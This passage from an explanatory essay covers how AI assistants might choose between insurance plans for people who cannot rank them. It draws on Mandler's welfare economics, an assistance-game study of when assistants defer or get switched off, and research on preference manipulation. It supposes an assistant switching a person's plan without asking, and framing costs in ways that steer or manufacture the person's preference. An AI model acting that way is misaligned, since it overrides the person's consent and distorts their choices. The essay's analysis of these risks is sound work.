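This rule requires the assistant to keep a record of its earlier picks. In the simulations of trading policies, forgetting was the main weakness of following precedents, but software can avoid this by keeping a complete log. If the assistant tosses a coin and picks the flexible plan, it then treats free choice as worth at least $1,000 a year. It will therefore not switch the person back and forth while prices stay the same, or need another toss if the price difference falls.

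The first pick has no justification, yet it influences later ones, perhaps including decisions about dentists or physiotherapists. A developer who earns commission from an insurer could also easily abuse it by replacing the coin toss with a rule that always picks the flexible plan. Customers would find this hard to detect because they don't consider either plan worse than the other. Such abuse would be harder if the system tossed a separate coin for each customer and auditors could see the log.

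### A warning from public policy

Governments face a version of this problem when they decide how clean a river should be. Suppose each resident of a town would pay at most $20 for a small improvement in water quality, and would need at least $80 to accept an equally small deterioration. Each such improvement costs the town $50 per resident, each such deterioration saves it $50 per resident, and residents share the costs and savings equally.

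| Values the town uses | Clean up one step for $50 | Allow one step more pollution to save $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 for a gain, $80 for a loss | Reject | Reject |
| $20 for both | Reject | Accept |
| $80 for both | Accept | Reject |

In the first row, the current water quality passes the test, but a slightly better or worse level would also pass if residents had the same values there. Mandler (2008) shows in *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* that any price between the two figures supports the status quo. If a new factory slightly changes the costs or benefits of clean water, the current level usually still passes. Under this test, then, a small harm that economists would ordinarily want to correct needs no response.

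Economists commonly call an arrangement efficient if no change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If each person has a single rate at which they would trade two goods, two people with different rates can make a trade that helps both. If each person instead has a range of rates, there may be no such trade as long as the ranges overlap, and they usually still overlap after a small change to the arrangement. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2014) finds that even a little variation in people's preferences across circumstances can make every allocation efficient.

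According to Mandler, applied economists avoid this paralysis by using the smallest valuations people report, which biases their advice against public goods such as a clean environment. In the example, they would use $20 for both gains and losses, and the town would approve more pollution. Using $80 for both would favour a clean-up just as arbitrarily. Choosing between WTP and WTA is therefore a value judgement, even when it looks technical. An assistant that always uses the lower of the values people place on free choice has the same bias against flexibility and other benefits that are hard to price.

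The higher figures may be inflated because the surveys offered no real incentives. This supports a narrower range, such as $20 to $50, but does not show that the lowest figure is right.

Mandler (2025), in *Welfare and Policymaking*, proposes a way to judge policies without measuring preferences. A policy passes the "availability test" if people can still afford whatever they bought before. They may not be better off, but nobody can legitimately object to the change. A similar test would help with the insurance defaults. An insurer could move a customer to the cheaper plan only if the customer could return to the flexible plan at the old price. This rule would have blocked the two moves that ended in a $400 increase. But the test does not determine which plan to pick, and someone would have to pay to keep old prices available when costs rise.

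Another proposal helps when an assistant serves several people. In the 2016 paper, Mandler has a planner add up the gains to different people within each group of goods, without ranking the groups for any individual. Suppose an assistant divides a fixed number of tutoring hours and physiotherapy sessions between two siblings. It can give each hour of tutoring to whoever would gain more from it, and do the same with physiotherapy, without knowing how either sibling would trade one for the other. If the benefit of each service does not depend on the other, and each extra hour or session adds less than the last, there is a single best division. The assistant still has to compare one sibling's gains with the other's, and the method does not make that easier. Nor does it help with the insurance choice, where the difficult comparison is within one person.

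### When the assistant leaves the decision to the person

Benavoli and colleagues adapt the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, to study when an assistant should let a person decide. The players are a person and an assistant whose only aim is to maximise the person's utility. The person knows their own utility functions, but the assistant has to learn them from a record of the person's choices. The assistant then proposes a change and can make it at once, do nothing, or defer to the person. If it defers, the person either allows the change or switches the assistant off, which leaves things as they were.

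When the person has several utility functions, each move has a separate payoff under each function. The assistant can be sure that one move is better than another only if its payoff is higher under every function. Suppose the person has the flexible plan and the assistant, which knows both of the person's views, proposes the cheaper one.

| Assistant's move | Gain if free choice is worth $600 | Gain if free choice is worth $1,600 |
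|---|---|---|
| Switch plans at once | +$400 | −$600 |
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Defer | $0 | $0 |

The model assumes that the person allows a change only if they definitely prefer it, so deferring has the same result as doing nothing. The game therefore includes status quo maintenance, and whoever sets the default keeps their power.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that if the person makes no mistakes, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other move is better for them on every view. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where deferring to such a person is always at least as good as the other moves. In the table, switching at once is not dominated either, so the result does not rule out switching without asking. A developer who wants the assistant to ask in such cases has to add a separate rule.

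Even the weaker guarantee depends on how the assistant handles its own uncertainty. Suppose it knows that a switch would gain the person $900 on one view and lose them $100 on the other, but it doesn't know which view is which and considers both possibilities equally likely. The person would refuse either way, so deferring gains nothing. Switching without asking gains an average of $400 on each view, so an assistant that compares average payoffs, as in the standard game, would switch even though the person was certain to refuse. The guarantee holds if the assistant compares the moves separately for each possibility.

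The case for deferring also weakens if the person makes mistakes. An assistant that knows the person's utilities exactly then has no reason to defer, and whether an uncertain assistant should defer depends on the details. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with one utility function and an error-prone person. An assistant that relied on a single best estimate of the utility never deferred, while assistants that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantees can fail if the assistant and the person hold different beliefs about the world, such as how often the person will need a specialist.

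### Helping people form preferences

An assistant could also help the person form a preference between the plans, since some gaps may close with a little help. Mandler gives the example of someone comparing two jobs, one with a higher salary and a longer commute. The choice may become easy once they work out that the extra salary is a trivial wage for the time spent driving. An assistant could point out that the person has seen two specialists outside the network in five years, so the flexible plan has cost an extra $2,500 per visit. This may narrow the range without closing it.

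The same assistant could describe the extra cost as less than $3 a day, which is equally true and makes the flexible plan sound cheap. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that asking about a preference is itself an intervention, because people often construct their answers from the comparison in front of them. In the psychological research it reviews, people tend to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People who cannot rank two plans are therefore likely to be especially easy to influence. If an assistant enrols someone in the flexible plan after a coin toss, and the person later says they prefer it, the assistant may have created the preference that seems to confirm its choice.

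Kanwal and Tran accept some AI influence on people's preferences. They argue that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, and that schools and public health services already shape preferences deliberately, for example by discouraging smoking. They want developers to govern AI's influence so that people develop values they endorse on reflection, undistorted by manipulation. On this view, an assistant that helps someone think through their medical needs can give that person more control over the decision.

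Acting on that distinction is difficult. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) also separate changes of value that a person would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation. They argue that a preference ranking cannot show the difference because it contains no reasons. Someone who puts their career before their relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They propose models that represent what people value and why, but admit that such models are still mostly theoretical.

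Much of the research on aligning AI with human values has not addressed this problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on the subject and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample may overstate how common this is, because every paper in it cites at least one of four influential works, three of them on learning from human feedback. It also omits the newest research, since the papers date from 2016 to 2024.

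Developers could test whether an assistant steers people's preferences without first deciding which changes of preference are legitimate. They could randomly vary which plan the assistant describes first and whether it gives the extra cost per visit or per day, then ask people a month later which plan they prefer. If the presentation made a large difference, much of the preference would be coming from the assistant. The assistant could then show each person both descriptions and, if their answer changed with the presentation, continue to treat the plans as unranked.
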